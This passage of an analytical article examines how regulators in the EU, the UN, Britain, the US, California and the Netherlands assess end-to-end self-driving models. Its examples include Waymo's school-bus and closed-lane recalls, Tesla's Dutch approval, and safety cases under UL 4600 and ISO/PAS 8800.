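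A new model can fail fewer regression tests than the old one and still have new faults. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 10,000 tests and the new one fails 80. The engineers may have fixed 20 failures and caused none, or fixed 60 and caused 40. They therefore need to compare the two models test by test and look most closely at the tests that only the new model fails.

Some new faults will not appear in the tests. If retraining creates a fault that affects one situation in 50,000, a random set of 10,000 situations has only an 18% chance of including an affected one. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and meets one situation per mile would encounter the fault about 80 times a week.

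The school-bus fault was itself a side effect of an update. Waymo changed how its system predicts other road users, and this made an older feature for priority vehicles malfunction. Waymo's system has parts that engineers can examine separately, but testing still missed the fault and it reached the road. Engineers who retrain an end-to-end model have even less information for deciding which old behaviour to retest.

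### Whether quick fixes remove the cause

Developers argue that fast repair across a fleet makes roads safer even when individual fixes are imperfect. Waymo updated every car affected by the school-bus fault in 12 days, whereas human drivers who pass school buses have to be caught one at a time. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, the company calls its November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology. It reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault or the autumn's closed-lane incidents, and its crash record stayed good through many software versions.

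Waymo also believed that the November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five other vehicles passed the same bus in the 12 January incident, which makes this easier to believe. But calculating how often Waymo's cars fail requires the number of school buses they met as well as the number of violations. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of buses in its information request.

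Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argues that Waymo fixes individual incidents without addressing their underlying causes. By June 2026 he counted three problems where a quick fix had led to further incidents and eventually a recall: school buses, freeway construction zones and flooded roads. In the flood case, a car could slow for water it couldn't cross but fail to stop. Koopman thinks Waymo should have begun a thorough investigation after the first construction-zone incident on 11 April, without waiting for the five more that followed a week later.

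The freeway incidents have since strengthened Koopman's case. Cars entered closed lanes again after an update that was meant to help them recognise closures, and three more did so within days of the next update. Each update may still have reduced the rate of such entries. Eight entries in just over five weeks could even be an improvement on seven in a single day, depending on how many closures the cars passed correctly, but Waymo's filing on the earlier entries does not include that number. California's regulator acted without it, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Rivers reports, because people were working in those lanes.

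The school-bus case is less clear. Waymo found a specific cause, but the later violations may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did. If NHTSA finds that remote assistants caused most of them, the software repair may have worked even though the service as a whole still failed. If it finds that cars were again moving off by themselves, Waymo's diagnosis was incomplete.

Engineers can test a diagnosis by using it to predict failures that haven't yet happened on the road. If misplaced priorities sent the cars into closed lanes, then the old software should also steer into a closed lane to avoid other hazards beside it, such as a lorry drifting over or debris on the road. Engineers could check this in simulation, then see whether the new software stays out of the closed lane in every case. If the old software stays out too, they have probably misunderstood the fault, even if the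 new version handles all the recorded incidents.

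## What should be enough for approval

Regulators have to decide about a driving model before most of its failures have happened. So far, they have not required companies to explain how the network reaches its decisions. European authorities ask for documents, tests, an audit of the company and reports after release. The US federal government lets companies release their systems and steps in when something goes wrong.

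### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the conditions for vehicles without a human driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in a predefined car park. A private car meant to drive itself anywhere can't get approval under it.

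The maker first submits a file on the automated driving system (ADS), covering its operational design domain, sensors, software architecture, response to faults and test results. One entry on the form is for the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". This is the closest the form comes to requiring an explanation of how the system decides, and the maker of an end-to-end model could presumably complete the entry by describing the training.

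The tests have to include ordinary traffic, critical situations such as low sun glaring into a camera, and failures of the vehicle's components. The authority runs its own tests and checks whether the maker's simulations are credible. It also audits the maker's safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and dealing with incidents. After approval, the maker has to monitor the vehicles and report on their safety.

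The overall standard is that the vehicle must not be riskier than a manually driven one in a comparable service. The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles running day and night. The Commission demands so much documentation because these systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests to be enough.

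### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the EU members, and requires them to recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template that countries such as the US and China can turn into national law (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, Inside Global Tech, from the law firm Covington, 2026).

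UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the binding text, Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. According to the UN's treaty notice of 30 July (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027.

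Both texts require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer has to show this with a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Vehicles also need a recorder, and a proposed amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require it to keep camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. These images can show that a cyclist was visible, but not whether the network responded to the cyclist.

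Some governments think end-to-end models may need more than this. In an October 2026 paper, Japan lists limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding root causes after accidents as problems. Japan proposes that the working group discuss requirements specific to end-to-end systems and then amend the rules. The group's final drafts for the next phase are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so any such requirement is probably years away.

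Updates are a more immediate problem. A UN paper on AI, again summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version that needs to be revalidated and reassessed. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training and changes, partly to avoid re-approving each update. That would suit a company that retrains every few weeks. But regulators would then rely on the company's process to catch side effects, and Waymo's process did not catch the school-bus fault.

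### Britain, the US government and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard of careful and competent human driving. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The Act is not yet a full approval system. In July, Gardner (2026) wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* that the government still had to develop the secondary legislation on approval, licensing and monitoring. Those rules will determine what data companies must hand over, and could in principle require explanations too.

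In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026. NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Now that the UN forum has adopted the template, the US is expected to start incorporating it or explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, but comments stay open until July 2027.

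NHTSA came closer than the European rules do to requiring an explanation when it asked Waymo about its cars' decisions around school buses. But it asked about particular incidents, after they had happened.

California requires permits for testing and for deployment. Its Vehicle Code also requires a device that stores the system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The state can withdraw a permit or narrow it, as it did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Recorded data helps a regulator only if the company hands over all of it, and one of the state's grounds for suspending Cruise's permits in 2023 was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

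| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Explanation of decisions | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force for three uses | Not required | Required |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until late January | Not required | Required |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Detailed rules unfinished | Undecided | Detailed rules to come |
| US federal government | No specific safety rule | Only on request, after incidents | Crash reports required |
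| California | Permits required | Not required | 30 seconds before a collision |

### How the Dutch authority assessed Tesla

Tesla's supervised software reached European roads by another route, because the law treats it as driver assistance. Electrek (2026) reported that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 under UN Regulation 171. That regulation keeps the driver responsible. The car's sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has their hands free to take the wheel.

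RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. RDW made over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the software in Europe. It compared data from those test vehicles with data from recent Teslas without the software. Its experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the statistical analysis. RDW does not mention examining the network itself.

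For supervised driving, this is a serious assessment, and RDW did much of the testing itself. But 1.8 million kilometres is too short a distance to show much about crashes. Human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates would have had four or five crashes serious enough for a police report over that distance. Near misses or driver interventions would provide more data, but RDW has not published which measures it compared or how it allowed for differences between test drivers and ordinary owners.

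RDW's conclusion became more cautious between April, when it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and June, when it called it "at least as safe". RDW attributes the system's safety to strict monitoring of the driver, so its claim, like Tesla's crash figures, describes the driver and the model together.

After approval, RDW required monthly reports instead of annual ones. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". At the American death rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.15 deaths over that distance, so zero deaths would be likely even if the system were no safer than a human driver. RDW doesn't define "relevant", and it withholds some information because Tesla considers it commercially sensitive.

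The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation, disputes the approval. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, it argues that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a safety benefit. ETSC also points to a Reuters report from June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW replies that it verified the data and did not rely on them alone. Outsiders can't judge which side is right without seeing the analysis.

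One change since then is easier to check. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved a lower cap on how far the software may exceed the speed limit. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the maximum speed falls from 150 to 110 km/h. A regulator can test such a cap without knowing why the network prefers a certain speed.

The approval is not yet valid across the EU. Member states will discuss it on 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and may vote that day, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). A vote in favour would also oblige the Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171. ETSC objects, in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, that a closed meeting about one product would then decide policy for every carmaker.

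### One branch of a safety case

A safety case can show exactly where an approval depends on something nobody knows. The best-known standard for writing one is UL 4600, which Koopman helped to create and the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Under the standard, the developer states claims about the vehicle and supports each one with an argument and evidence, and an independent assessor looks for gaps. UL 4600 sets no pass marks and prescribes no particular tests, but its long lists of topics make it harder for the developer to leave out an awkward one.

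Suppose a robotaxi company has an end-to-end model and a separate layer that checks each trajectory. Its fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets a blocked lane every 100 miles, or 40,000 a week. One branch of its safety case, with invented numbers, could look like this:

| Part of the argument | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The fleet drives into a blocked lane less than once every two weeks | The three statements below |
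| Model | It plans to enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 blocked lanes | 3,000 random blocked lanes in simulation, none entered |
| Checking layer | It misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those plans | 300 such plans, all stopped |
| Independence | The layer is no worse at catching plans in the scenes where the model fails | **Assumption** |

If all three statements hold, the fleet enters at most 40,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.4 blocked lanes a week, which satisfies the claim. The two test results also depend on the simulated lanes being a fair sample of the real ones, and the company can support that by repeating some of the tests on a track.

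The independence assumption is harder to support, because it depends on what the model and the checking layer respond to. Suppose both recognise a blocked lane by its cones, and one blocked lane in 2,000 has no cones. The chance that none of the 3,300 tests includes such a lane is about one in five, and in that case the company passes them all. But the fleet would drive into 20 blocked lanes a week, 50 times the calculated limit.

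The company can test for this by removing the cones, but both parts could rely on some other cue that nobody has thought of. If engineers understood how both parts work internally, they could argue directly that the parts are independent. Without that understanding, the company should list independence as an assumption in its safety case and describe what would count against it.

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. In the example, the company could count how often the checking layer steps in at a lane without cones, and reopen the argument if the count exceeds a set limit. Indicators can also measure close calls. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When danger was ranked by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a crash ranked above normal driving about 88% of the time.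 Tracking this distance could warn a company earlier than waiting for crashes would, though it wouldn't show why the car got so close.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained networks

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers the parts of a vehicle that learn from data. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then specify what the training and test data must contain, analyse how errors could cause harm, test the system, and monitor it in use. Developers present all of this in an argument much like a branch of a safety case. The specification doesn't require them to explain every decision the system makes.

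This works well for a network with a narrow job. If a network only detects pedestrians, engineers can require it to find 99.99% of those within 50 metres and check that the data include children, wheelchairs and darkness. An end-to-end model does nearly all of the driving, so its requirements are almost the same as those for the whole car. Engineers can't tell from a requirement like "don't hit pedestrians" which data are missing. Developers can still apply the specification, but it is less useful here because much of its value came from breaking the problem into smaller parts.

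### Tracing decisions to explicit rules

Some people want approval to depend on reasons that an authority can follow. The opinion piece *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* (Horrocks, 2026) argues that the difficulty is proving how such cars think. Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells software for reasoning with explicit rules and is now owned by Samsung. He therefore has a commercial interest in the demand for traceable decisions. That demand still deserves an answer, because a rule-based system can list the facts and rules behind each conclusion.

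Mobileye published a well-known rule of this kind in 2017. It defines the smallest safe distance to a car ahead:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the automated car and *w* that of the car ahead. The formula assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes at *B*. The automated car may accelerate at *a* during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at *b* or harder. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of half a second, and *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 22 metres. A checking layer can reject any trajectory that comes closer, and an investigator can repeat the calculation.

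But the rule layer's inputs still come from perception. If the car is 15 metres behind a lorry and a network puts the gap at 30, the layer approves a trajectory that is safe only at 30. The decision is wrong even though the record of it is traceable. Rules are also hard to write for trade-offs such as Tesla's example of the puddle. Explicit rules are a good way to limit what an end-to-end model may do, but they can't replace evidence about the model in the many situations where several trajectories satisfy every rule and some are much worse than others.

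### Testing on the public

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU rules for driverless vehicles never resolve the uncertainty before approval. The rules confine the system to an operational design domain, assess its overall behavior instead of its mechanisms, and continue testing it on public roads. Eriksson argues that this makes other road users subjects in an experiment that keeps being extended.

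Eriksson starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three kinds of opacity: companies keep algorithms secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and trained models are too complex even for experts. He adds a fourth source, the behaviour that emerges when a vehicle operates in an open physical environment. Inspecting the network therefore could not remove all the uncertainty before release, because even engineers who understood it completely would not know everything the vehicle would encounter on the street.

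Regulators and industry usually reply that staged release with monitoring is how to manage that uncertainty. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the UN rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology". CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises them for judging outcomes without favouring any technology. CLEPA represents suppliers who want to sell these systems, but the case for monitoring after release is sound, since no developer can drive enough miles beforehand.

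Releasing a model in stages limits the harm from a very bad system, but is less reliable at detecting a fairly bad one. Suppose a company limits a new model to a million miles in the first stage. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A model with ten times that rate would average about two serious crashes in this stage, with an 88% chance of at least one. A model with twice the human rate would have only a 34% chance of at least one, so it would probably go on to the next stage.

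Eriksson is therefore right that approval leaves the question open, and the regulators are right that they can't answer it beforehand. The remaining dispute is over whether the experiment is run properly. A drug trial has volunteers, an independent board that can stop it and, at least in principle, published results. Pedestrians never volunteered, which strengthens the case for having such a board and publishing the results.

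Europe is weak on both. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, the American agency that investigated the school-bus incident in Austin. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, ETSC calls for an EU agency that would collect data, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings. Outsiders can follow Waymo's failures in some detail because American agencies publish recall reports and investigations. RDW could narrow the gap with America now by publishing Tesla's monthly figures, along with its definition of a relevant incident.
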